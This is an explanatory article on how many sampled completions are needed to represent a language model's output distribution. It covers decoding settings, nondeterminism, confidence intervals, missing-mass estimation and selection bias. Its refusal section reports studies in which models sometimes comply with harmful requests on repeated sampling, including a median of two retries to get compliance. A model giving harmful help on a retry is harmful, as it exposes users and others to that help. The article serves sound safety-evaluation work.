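# Whether a few sampled outputs can represent a language model's output distribution

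## What is a model's output distribution, and what is a logged completion?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. In most products, the surrounding software then picks one piece at random, in proportion to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to all possible completions, for a fixed prompt and fixed sampling settings. A logged completion is a single text produced this way and saved.

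People who evaluate models usually have only logged completions, not the distribution. They read five answers, or one, and conclude that the model refuses a certain request or can solve a certain problem. Ethnographers who recorded oral recitations had a similar difficulty, because a performer's next rendition often differed from the recorded one. Whether a few texts can represent the process that produced them depends partly on statistics and partly on what the reader wants to know.

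### From scores to a text

Models work in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI agents, describes the loop that generates text. The model takes in all the text so far and computes one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. A component called the decoder picks a token and appends it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the longer text.

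The probability of a whole completion $y$ for a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed in the light of the tokens before it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This product shrinks quickly as a text gets longer. Even a very predictable thousand-token answer, in which each token had probability 0.9, would have a probability of only about $10^{-46}$. The number of possible texts also grows quickly with length. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ different twenty-token texts.

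The decoder has settings, and they change the probabilities. Temperature, written $T$, divides every raw score $z_i$ before softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. Truncated sampling removes the unlikely tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, while nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. The temperature formula divides by zero at $T = 0$, so software normally uses greedy decoding at that setting.

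Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example in which a customer-support agent chooses among four actions with raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The temperature rows below are theirs, and the other rows are calculated from the same scores at $T = 1$.

| Setting | Look up order | Escalate | Ask for details | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| T = 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
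| T = 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.760 | 0.240 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.649 | 0.206 | 0.145 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model and its scores are the same in every row, but a denial is roughly a hundred times more likely at $T = 2$ than at $T = 0.5$, and impossible under either form of truncation. An evaluator could draw a million completions with nucleus sampling, see no denial, and correctly conclude that this configuration doesn't produce one, but learn little about other configurations. "The model's distribution" is shorthand for the distribution of a model with a particular prompt and settings.

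This makes a log without its settings hard to interpret, and people sometimes get the settings wrong. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of automated penetration testing, Anthropic's Claude was supposed to run at temperature 0.3, but the study's software never sent that value, so Claude ran at the default of 1.0. Overload errors on Anthropic's servers also cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs and caused most of the variation in the log.

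### Texts and kinds of text

There is little to estimate at the level of exact wording. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when two models were repeatedly sent identical prompts at temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. Each of these texts appeared once and will probably never appear again.

Evaluators therefore nearly always work with something coarser. A grader, which may be a person, a rule or another model, assigns each text to a category such as "refusal" or "correct". The rate of a category is the total probability of all the texts that fall into it:

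$$P(\text{category}) = \sum_{y \,\in\, \text{category}} p(y \mid x)$$

A category can have a high rate even when each text in it has a tiny probability, which is why counting a sample can work. The category-level distribution depends on the grader as well as the model. Similar wording is a poor guide to category. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of two database queries, one for customers whose status is "active" and one for customers whose status is "active" or "pending". The queries are nearly the same, but their results may differ a great deal. Two long answers may also both be correct while sharing hardly a phrase.

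A prompt's completions might fall into four kinds, with these rates: A, a helpful answer (70%); B, a refusal (25%); C, a wrong answer (4.9%); and D, a text that does real harm (0.1%).

Whether a sample represents this distribution depends on which property an evaluator wants to measure. A single draw gives the most common kind of answer 70% of the time, and a few more draws quickly improve the chance of identifying it correctly. For estimating the refusal rate, a single completion is nearly useless, and even ten give a wide confidence interval. An evaluator who cares about the range of answers needs to see all four kinds, and one who cares about the worst case needs to see D, which appears on average once in a thousand draws.

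These aims can conflict. A file of four texts, one of each kind, shows the full range but makes D look as common as A. Ten texts in the right proportions (seven of A, two or three of B, perhaps one of C) leave out D. Anthologies of striking model outputs tend to show the range, while benchmark scores tend to reflect the proportions, and each can do so accurately.

### Why the greedy completion is not a summary

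Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, does not necessarily produce the model's most typical answer. It may not even produce the most probable completion, because it chooses one token at a time without comparing whole completions.

Greedy decoding can misrepresent how a model usually responds. Suppose a model refuses a request 25% of the time and helps 70% of the time. Every refusal opens with "Sorry", while the helpful answers open with one of ten equally likely words. "Sorry" then has a probability of 25% as the first token, and each helpful opening has 7%. Greedy decoding picks "Sorry" because it is the most probable first token and, if that word commits the model to refusing, produces a refusal on every run. An evaluator who relies on this output will report that the model refuses a request it usually helps with under ordinary sampling.

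Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared benchmark scores under greedy decoding with the average over 16 to 128 runs sampled at temperature 1.0 without truncation. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 58.5 with greedy decoding and averaged 31.8 with sampling, and its best and worst sampled runs were 18.3 points apart. GPT-4-Turbo scored 89.6 with greedy decoding and averaged 84.1 with sampling. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instructions, Llama-3-8B instead did slightly better with sampling. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark, Qwen2-7B scored slightly higher than Llama-3-8B with greedy decoding (23.7 against 23.5) but lower with sampling (16.1 against 18.4).

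These models are from 2024 and mostly small, and untruncated sampling at temperature 1.0 hurts performance on code, where one odd token can break a program. The gaps are therefore probably not the same size in current systems. But they arise because a greedy score measures a different distribution from the one users get when the product samples, which is still true of current systems.

### Variation at temperature zero

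On most servers, greedy decoding does not return the same text every time, even though it should in principle. This happens because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round as they go, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In the standard format, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post of September 2025, attributes changes in the last digits of a user's scores to variation in batch size. Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, so the batch size depends on other people's traffic, and the low-level routines add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. For ordinary text generation, the post rejects the common explanation that the parallel cores of a graphics chip finish, and therefore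 add, in an unpredictable order. It reports that the same computation run on the same inputs gives results that match to the last bit.

A last-digit difference usually has no visible effect. It changes the winning token only when the top two scores are nearly equal, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and either "eggs" (0.500) or "butter" (0.499). A tiny perturbation reverses the order, and the model then continues a different text.

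Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". These counts reflect which batch sizes the server happened to run, not the probabilities the model assigned to the two phrases. Batch size can change the chosen token only when the top candidates are nearly tied, so ordinary sampling at temperature 1 would presumably produce the two phrases about equally often.

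Other measurements vary with the system and with what the researchers counted. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, exact repeats at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b. Grades vary less than the text does. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that repeated greedy runs of the same question produced different text but differed in correctness in only 0.2 to 4.9% of cases. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites earlier work in which factors other than batching, namely the type and number of graphics chips and the number format, also changed the outputs and accuracy of reasoning models under greedy decoding.

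The same noise is present above temperature zero, where it shifts the distribution itself. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts 50 times on four kinds of chip and recorded token probabilities instead of texts. About 90% of the probabilities they tracked moved by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% moved by as much as 5%. The large movements occurred at tokens with middling probabilities, because under softmax a small change in a token's score changes its probability $p$ in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and almost 0 when $p$ is near 0 or 1. Fu and colleagues conclude that the noise can substantially affect sampled text. It can change any one text, but sampled texts would vary even without it. An evaluator needs to know whether the noise changes the rate of refusals or errors, which can't be determined from token probabilities alone.

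### Should evaluators remove the variability?

Thinking Machines Lab treats the variation at temperature zero as a defect and fixes it with routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these routines, all thousand Feynman answers were identical. Joshi and colleagues object to making this the norm. They argue that a language model implements a distribution, not a function from prompts to strings, so an evaluation that keeps one canonical answer per prompt discards the distribution it is meant to measure. Such evaluations, they say, reward reproducing a fixed answer, miss solutions that only some reasoning paths reach, and make a model look safe because a rare harmful completion never appears in the one greedy run. In the example above, an evaluator whose greedy completion is an A will never see D. They want developers to aim for stable frequencies across repeated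 runs and stable meaning across rewordings, rather than bitwise-identical outputs.

The argument about rare harms is sound and needs no experiment. The paper's experimental evidence is weaker than its rhetoric. The experiments compared one greedy answer with the majority vote of ten answers sampled at temperature 0.7, on four language-understanding tasks. Voting retained more of its accuracy when the inputs were reworded. For Claude, accuracy on altered inputs was 85 to 91% of the original accuracy with voting and 79 to 82% with greedy decoding. But a vote of ten has an advantage over a single answer that has little to do with preserving variability. It also reduces the distribution to its most common answer, which is only one of the properties an evaluator might want.

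Joshi and colleagues accept deterministic runs for debugging and regression tests, where the case for them is strong. If a system's behaviour changes after an update, fixing the randomness helps show whether the prompt, the parser or the model version is responsible. Hydari and Iqbal recommend such runs as diagnostic controls and for replaying incidents when the log has enough detail, but they advise teams to measure production behaviour over many runs.

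Sampling can be repeatable without greedy decoding, which resolves much of the dispute. A decoder's "random" draws come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes a serving system that combines the batch-proof routines with a separate seed for each request, which makes results repeatable at temperatures above zero. An evaluator can then draw a thousand different completions from the intended distribution and later regenerate any one of them exactly. LMSYS reports an average slowdown of 34.35%, compared with 61.5% for the version from Thinking Machines Lab.

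## What can a small sample prove about the whole distribution?

Suppose an evaluator draws five completions from the earlier example, in which a prompt yields a helpful answer (A) 70% of the time, a refusal (B) 25%, a wrong answer (C) 4.9% and a harmful text (D) 0.1%. The probability that at least three of the five are A is

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84$$

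so the sample has the right majority about 84% of the time. It does much worse on the rest of the distribution. A category with rate $p$ fails to appear in $n$ draws with probability $(1-p)^n$, which means that five draws miss B 24% of the time, C 78% of the time and D 99.5% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing D at least once, the evaluator needs $0.999^n$ to fall to 0.05, which takes about 3,000 draws.

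These calculations start from known rates. A real evaluator has only the sample and must work out which rates are compatible with it, which is harder. If four of the five completions are A, the true rate of A could be anywhere from about 28% to 99.5%, so A is probably the majority output, but the sample doesn't prove it. Five out of five would be better evidence, because a category with a rate of one half or less fills all five places at most 3.1% of the time ($0.5^5$). Such a category can fill four out of four 6.3% of the time, so five agreeing completions are the smallest sample that can establish a majority at the usual 95% standard. In this example, only 17% of samples contain five A's.

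### Intervals for a rate

If 3 of 10 completions are refusals, the obvious estimate of the refusal rate is 30%. The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the range of rates that fit the count. Its lower end is the rate $p_L$ at which three or more refusals would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate $p_U$ at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

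$$\sum_{k=3}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{10-k}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{10}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{10-k}=0.025$$

Solving these gives about 7% and 65%. The ten completions are therefore consistent with a refusal rate of 10% or of 60%. If the sample is a single completion and it is a refusal, the interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. The "95%" describes the procedure. If evaluators computed such intervals for many samples, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

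The table gives the interval for an observed rate of 30% at several sample sizes, along with two figures for rare events. The next subsection derives the bound in the third column.

| Completions drawn | Interval if 30% are refusals | Highest rate compatible with a category that never appeared | Chance of seeing D at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% to 65% | 26% | 1% |
| 100 | 21% to 40% | 3% | 9.5% |
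| 1,000 | 27% to 33% | 0.3% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 28% to 32% | 0.1% | 95% |

The interval narrows roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many completions.

A small sample can be enough to detect a large difference between two configurations. Suppose one refuses in five out of five completions and the other in none of five. If both had the same refusal rate, the five refusals would be equally likely to fall in any of 252 arrangements among the ten completions, and only 2 of those put all five on one side. The probability of such a split would be 0.8%, so the result is strong evidence that the configurations differ. But an evaluator would need roughly 330 completions from each configuration for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 25% to 35%.

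A single completion can prove that an output is possible. One harmful text shows that its probability under the sampling settings used is above zero, and one correct proof shows that the model can produce it. But an output's absence from a finite sample, however large, doesn't prove that the output is impossible.

### When an outcome never appears

An evaluator who draws $n$ completions and sees no harmful text can still put a ceiling on the rate. If the rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that the sample doesn't exclude at the 95% level:

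$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$, so the 95% upper bound on the rate $p$ of harmful completions, after $n$ clean ones, is approximately $3/n$. The exact formula gives 26% for ten completions (the approximation gives 30%) and 3% for a hundred. After ten clean completions, one answer in four could still be harmful. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean draws, so people who care about such rates use methods like importance sampling.

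A model can fail a problem on every sampled attempt and still solve it on a later one. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a study of how to make models try more varied approaches to hard mathematics problems, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues set aside 1,000 problems that Qwen2.5-32B had failed on all of 128 attempts. When the model made another 128 attempts at each by ordinary sampling, it solved 19% of them at least once. The researchers also collected problems that models of various sizes had failed on all of 100 attempts, and found that a further 50 attempts would solve between 11% and 18% of those.

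The model had not changed between the two rounds. Zero successes in 128 attempts is compatible with any success rate up to 2.3%, and a model with a rate of 0.5% would fail all 128 attempts about half the time. Although these problems went unsolved in 128 attempts, at least about a fifth of them were within the model's ability.

### How many draws researchers have used

The right sample size depends on which part of the distribution matters, and two studies show how far apart the answers can be. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, compared the words that a model predicts after the start of a passage with the words that people predict. For each of 2,687 contexts they drew 1,000 single-word continuations from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and had about 40 human answers. They measured disagreement with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences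 between the two sets of word probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_w |p(w)-q(w)|$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no word in common. Because 1,000 draws per context would have cost too much with larger models, they took random subsamples of 10, 20, 40 and 100 from the GPT-2 draws and checked how much the resulting distances differed from those based on all 1,000. They chose 40 as a reasonable compromise between cost and error.

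Forty draws suit this purpose because common words contribute most of the distance. They give little information about uncommon words. A word with a 1% probability has a 67% chance of not appearing in 40 draws, and a word that never appears could still have a probability of up to 7%. The sample size was chosen for single words and an average over many contexts, so that choice doesn't justify using 40 draws for long answers or to judge a single prompt.

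Two small samples from one source can look quite different. In the same study, Ilia and Aziz split the human answers for each context into two separate groups, and the average distance between the groups was 0.42. The distance between GPT-2 and people was 0.64. Much of that distance comes from sampling, because so few answers are spread over so many possible words. Someone who saw only the 0.64 would probably attribute all of it to the model.

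Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, needed far more draws because they studied rare successes. They wanted to predict pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds, for $k$ up to 10,000. They tested Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, many of which almost never solve the school and competition problems in the two benchmarks. They drew at least $2^{14}$ (16,384) completions per problem, then continued until they had ten successes or reached $2^{15}$ draws. This came to roughly 500 million completions for one benchmark and 400 million for the other.

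They drew so many samples because, with $n$ samples, a success rate below $1/n$ will probably look like zero. This rule of thumb is about right. At a rate of $1/n$, the chance of seeing no success is 37%, and it passes one half when the rate falls below about $0.7/n$. A problem with no success in 16,384 draws could still have a success rate of up to 0.018%. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar limit, with a sampling budget too small to measure single-attempt success rates below 1 in 10,000.

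Schaeffer and colleagues estimate the cost of the first benchmark at more than $112,000, but their formula uses 320,000 samples per problem, while the number in their text is 32,000. The true cost is probably closer to $11,000. Still, few evaluators will spend that much on 128 problems, and current models produce much longer completions than those in the estimate.

### The total probability of everything unseen

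The $3/n$ bound applies to a category that the evaluator named before looking at the sample, such as "harmful text". It doesn't limit the combined probability of everything that didn't appear. Suppose a model has 1,000 equally likely answers and an evaluator draws ten. Each unseen answer has a probability of 0.1%, but together they account for at least 99% of the distribution. Statisticians call this combined probability the missing mass. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) explains it with an urn of coloured balls. After some draws with replacement, the missing mass is the probability that the next ball has a colour not yet drawn.

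The usual estimate comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If $\Phi_1$ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in a sample of $n$, the estimate is

$$\hat{M}_0 = \frac{\Phi_1}{n}$$

The share of sampled completions whose kind appears only once estimates the probability that another completion would be of a kind not yet seen. If we remove one completion from a sample of $n$, it would be new to someone who had drawn only the other $n-1$ exactly when its kind appears once in the full sample. The share of such completions is therefore the share of cases in which the removed completion would have been new, when each is removed in turn.

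Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 times to name a new café. Twelve names appear once, eight appear twice, and the rest appear more often. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, the probability that the next completion is a name not yet on the list, is 12/100, or 12%. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, showed that in large samples the squared error of this estimate averages about $(s(1-s)+t)/n$, where $n$ is the number of completions, $s$ is the share of completions whose kind (here, the name) appears exactly once, and $t$ is the share whose kind appears exactly twice. In the café example $s$ is 0.12 and $t$ is 0.16, which gives a typical error of about 5 percentage points. They also proved that the worst-case squared error is about $0.61/n$ for the Good–Turing estimate and at least about $0.25/n$ for any estimator, so no other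 estimator could do dramatically better in every case. Lee and Böhme used a search algorithm to find estimators with about 80% of the Good–Turing squared error, but for samples with at least as many draws as there are kinds.

The estimate of the missing mass can be far off when the sample is very small. For ten draws from the A-B-C-D example, the estimate averages 5.1% over many samples, close to the average missing mass of 4.5%. But a sample of seven A's, two B's and one C gives an estimate of 10%, although the only missing kind is D, which has a probability of 0.1%. A sample of five A's gives an estimate of zero, although 30% of the distribution is missing.

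The estimate also depends on what counts as the same output. If every text in the sample is different, all $n$ of them appear exactly once and the estimate is $n/n = 1$. This is correct, since the next text will almost certainly be new too, but the estimate would be the same whether the model always gave the same advice in different words or never repeated its advice. It becomes informative only when the evaluator groups the texts, whether by category, final answer or meaning. The groups can also be too broad. If a grader puts every text into one group, the estimate is zero. An estimated missing mass is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the groups.

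Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, group by content in this way, but they apply the method to training data instead of outputs. They use the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data to estimate how much of the world's arbitrary information, such as who ate what for lunch, the data leaves out. Under idealised assumptions, they prove that a model whose probabilities match real frequencies must invent arbitrary facts at nearly that rate. They also note that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears exactly once however large the dataset becomes. If model outputs behave like this, the missing mass will shrink very slowly as an evaluator draws more completions.

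### What the calculations assume

The intervals and bounds above all assume that the completions are independent draws. Suppose software reuses ten random seeds ten times each, on a system where the same seed reproduces the same text. The 100 completions then contain only ten independent draws, so a harmful text that never appears could have a rate of up to 26%, rather than 3%. The items in a list within one completion aren't independent draws either. Ilia and Aziz asked ChatGPT for a next word in 40 separate requests, and also asked it once for a list of 40 words. The separate requests produced very little variety. The list was varied because they had asked for 40 options and each word followed the ones already written. Neither set was close to the human distribution, with an average distance of 0.82 for the list and 0.76 for the separate requests, but only the separate requests estimate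 the probabilities of ChatGPT's replies to a request for one word.

The distribution also has to stay fixed while the evaluator samples from it. If a provider updates the model during the run, the count combines outputs from two models, and later changes can make even a precise estimate out of date. A bound for one prompt doesn't apply to other prompts.

Grading errors matter most for rare categories, and drawing more completions does not correct them. If 0.1% of completions are harmful and a grader wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, then 1,000 draws will produce about ten false flags and one correct one, and the evaluator will overestimate the harm rate about elevenfold. If a grader instead misses half of the harmful texts, 100 completions without a flag are compatible with a harm rate of up to 5.9%, twice the bound for a grader that misses none.

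Finally, the evaluator must not choose which completions to count after seeing them. In *Riemann-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, each model made 100 independent attempts at every problem, and the published description states that the results don't rest on selected runs. Many collections of logged outputs come with no such assurance.

An evaluator can bias a sample without intending to mislead. If 70% of a model's outputs are helpful answers and 25% are refusals, discarding the refusals as "failed runs" raises the apparent rate of helpful answers to 93%. Stopping rules can also distort results. If the evaluator samples until the first refusal and reports one refusal out of the total number of completions, the reported refusal rate averages 46% instead of 25%, because the evaluator often stops after one or two draws.

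### Choosing the most striking of 100 outputs

People usually share a completion because it is remarkable. Suppose someone draws 100 completions from the example and publishes the worst one, choosing a D if there is one and otherwise a C. The published completion will be a D 9.5% of the time and a C 90% of the time. It will therefore be wrong or harmful 99.4% of the time, compared with 5% for a random completion. Similarly, a developer who shows the best of 100 attempts will almost always be able to show a success, even if the model succeeds on only 5% of attempts.

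Selection also changes what a reader can infer from a harmful text. If the text was a single random draw, rates below 5% are implausible at the 95% level, because a model with a lower rate would produce a harmful text less than 5% of the time. If it was the worst of 100, the relevant probability is that at least one of the 100 was harmful:

$$1-(1-p)^{100} \ge 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \ge 1-0.95^{1/100} \approx 0.05\%$$

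If a harmful example was picked from 100 draws instead of drawn once at random, the lower limit it sets on the model's harm rate is a hundred times smaller. The example also gives almost no help in telling high rates from moderate ones. In a single draw, a model with a 50% harm rate is five times as likely to produce a harmful completion as a model with a 10% rate, but in 100 draws either model would almost certainly produce at least one.

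The bias remains even if an evaluator reports the count honestly but does so only when something rare has turned up. Lee and Böhme give the average observed frequency of an item among samples in which it appears at least once:

$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)^n}$$

If 0.1% of a model's outputs are of type D, then samples containing at least one D will on average be about 20% D when they have five outputs and about 1% D when they have 100. Evaluators who publish only when they find a D will therefore overstate its rate on average, about 200-fold with samples of five and tenfold with samples of 100.

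The remedy is to report how many completions were drawn and how many were harmful, whatever the result. One harmful text in 100 gives an exact interval of 0.03% to 5.4%, which is wide but includes the true rate of D. If nobody recorded how many completions the person looked through, the published text proves only that the model can produce it.

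## How much do outputs vary when the same prompt is repeated?

A model gives the same answer to some prompts every time and succeeds on others about half the time. Researchers measuring this variation have used or recommended between three and about a thousand outputs per prompt. Much of the disagreement is due to differences in what they wanted to estimate.

### Prompts that nearly always get the same answer

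In *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, Smith asked five Claude models to pick a random name, about 37,500 times in all. When asked plainly for a male name at the default temperature, Claude Opus 4.5 returned "Marcus" in all 100 runs. A single sample would have represented this prompt's outputs almost completely, since by the rule of three, all other names together have a rate of at most 3%, at 95% confidence.

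An evaluator couldn't have known this from the first few draws, because five identical names are compatible with a rate as low as 55%. The result also comes from only one configuration. Smith tested 360 combinations of model, requested gender, wording and random text added to the prompt, with roughly 100 runs each, and only nine always produced the same name. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 71 different names in 92 runs in the most varied combination. Asking for variety sometimes backfired. When the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to imagine a uniform distribution over female names from every culture in history, it returned "Amara" 105 times out of 105. Smith's suggestion that Opus 4.5 gives "Marcus" 40% of its probability can't be right for the plain prompt, since a name with that rate would fill 100 runs about once in $10^{40}$ attempts.

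Longer answers rarely repeat word for word, but they can repeat ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had 25 models each answer "Write a metaphor involving time" 50 times and reported that the responses formed two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) criticizes the use of answers to different prompts as the baseline, because those would look less alike whoever wrote them. The 2025 paper also had no human answers for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the similarity comes from the models and how much from the prompt.

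According to the literature review in *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), researchers most often attribute narrow outputs to post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model's outputs were less varied after training on human preferences between answers than after training on example answers.

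### Refusals

Most harmful requests get the same type of response each time, but a sizeable minority don't. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B). Each model received each request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1. A grader model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label.

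That percentage would rise with more draws, because rarer labels would have more chances to appear. A more useful figure is how often a small sample gives the same label as the majority of the 20 completions. For Llama 3.1 8B, one draw matched the majority for 92.5% of prompts, three draws for 95.1%, and ten draws for 97.8%. One draw matched 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding, but only 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one draw under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when an evaluator pools several temperatures.

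These averages include the 68% of prompts that got the same label all 20 times, where sampling could not cause an error. On the other 32%, one draw was wrong about 23% of the time, three draws about 15% and ten draws about 7%. Labels varied most where the rules are unclear. Fewer than 16 of the 20 completions agreed for 89% of the 112 copyright-related requests, but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

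The true error on borderline prompts is probably higher than this, because Larsen drew the small samples from the same 20 completions that defined the majority. A sample of ten therefore makes up half of the completions it is checked against. In the analysis of single temperatures, the samples were checked against the majority of only five completions. If a model refused a request exactly half the time and complied the other half, the majority of three of those completions would match the majority of all five 81% of the time, even though the model has no majority answer.

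The grader also adds errors. Larsen used two graders, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they disagreed on 10.9% of the completions that both labelled. Going from three draws to ten reduces misclassification by only 2.7 percentage points, so the choice of grader may matter more than the extra draws. The Claude grader also labelled identical texts differently. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 produced the same text five times for 154 prompts, and the grader gave mixed labels on 9 of those prompts. If it was equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, grading noise would account for about 51 of the 81 label changes recorded for that model at temperature zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same check found mixed labels on only 1 of 643 prompts, so most of that model's label changes probably reflect real differences in its outputs.

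Larsen also calculates that someone who keeps repeating a request would need a median of two attempts to get compliance. This median covers only the 454 of 3,504 prompt-model combinations in which at least one completion complied. It mostly excludes prompts with compliance rates too low to show up in 20 completions, so it is weak evidence of how hard the typical refusal is to overcome.

### Failure rates

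A majority label is little help in estimating how many of a million users sending similar requests will get a bad answer. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) estimated failure rates for GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. Each model received about 90 safety prompts, with 100 draws per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, counted anything other than a safe and coherent response as a failure. Broadwater reports that the estimates settle after about 20 to 50 draws per prompt.

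A running average can settle and still be inaccurate, because the 51st draw can't move it by more than two percentage points, whatever the true rate. If 2 of 20 completions fail, the exact interval for that prompt runs from 1% to 32%, and if 5 of 50 fail, it runs from 3% to 22%. The average over all 90 prompts is much more precise, because 20 draws from each make 1,800 completions. Twenty to fifty draws per prompt are therefore plenty for estimating the average rate over these prompts, but they give only a rough rate for any one prompt.

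A small sample of outputs per prompt underestimates the number of prompts that can fail, but it doesn't bias the average failure rate, which has the same expected value with three draws as with a hundred. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, a companion paper (Broadwater, 2026), is therefore wrong about the average rate when it argues that three or fewer draws systematically underestimate failure. Its three-draw test found an average failure rate of 14.4%. In that test, 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model had no failures, but a prompt with a 10% failure rate has a 73% chance of producing none in three draws.

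In Broadwater's main example, two models had similar scores on a benchmark-style test with three draws per prompt, 0.978 for Gemma and 0.989 for GPT-OSS-20B. With 100 draws at temperature zero, their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%. The number of draws can't explain most of this contrast. The benchmark scale gives one point for a safe response, half a point for one that neither refuses outright nor gives harmful help, and zero for a harmful or incoherent one. On that scale, Gemma would score about 0.88 and GPT-OSS about 0.92 in the 100-draw test. Gemma's drop from 0.978 is too large to be chance in a test with about 270 completions, so the two tests must have differed in something besides the number of draws.

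The comparison also depends on what counts as a failure. If only harmful responses count, Gemma's failure rate is about four times that of GPT-OSS (5.4% against 1.3%). If responses that don't explicitly refuse also count, it is eleven times as high (19.5% against 1.7%), and if gibberish counts too, it is two and a half times as high. The grader's instructions require an explicit refusal of a harmful request, so a response that steers the user towards something safe still counts as a failure, and drawing more samples can't determine whether it should.

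### Data-science questions

Correctness can vary as much as refusal does. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) tested 41 of the 100 questions in their benchmark, which come from undergraduate statistics courses. They ran each question 100 times, mainly on GPT-4o at temperature 1. A run earned up to three points, for finishing the task, matching the reference answer and producing code that works. Scores did not vary on easy data-preparation questions. Runs of medium-difficulty questions about charts, and of hard ones about fitting predictive models, split almost evenly between complete success and failure.

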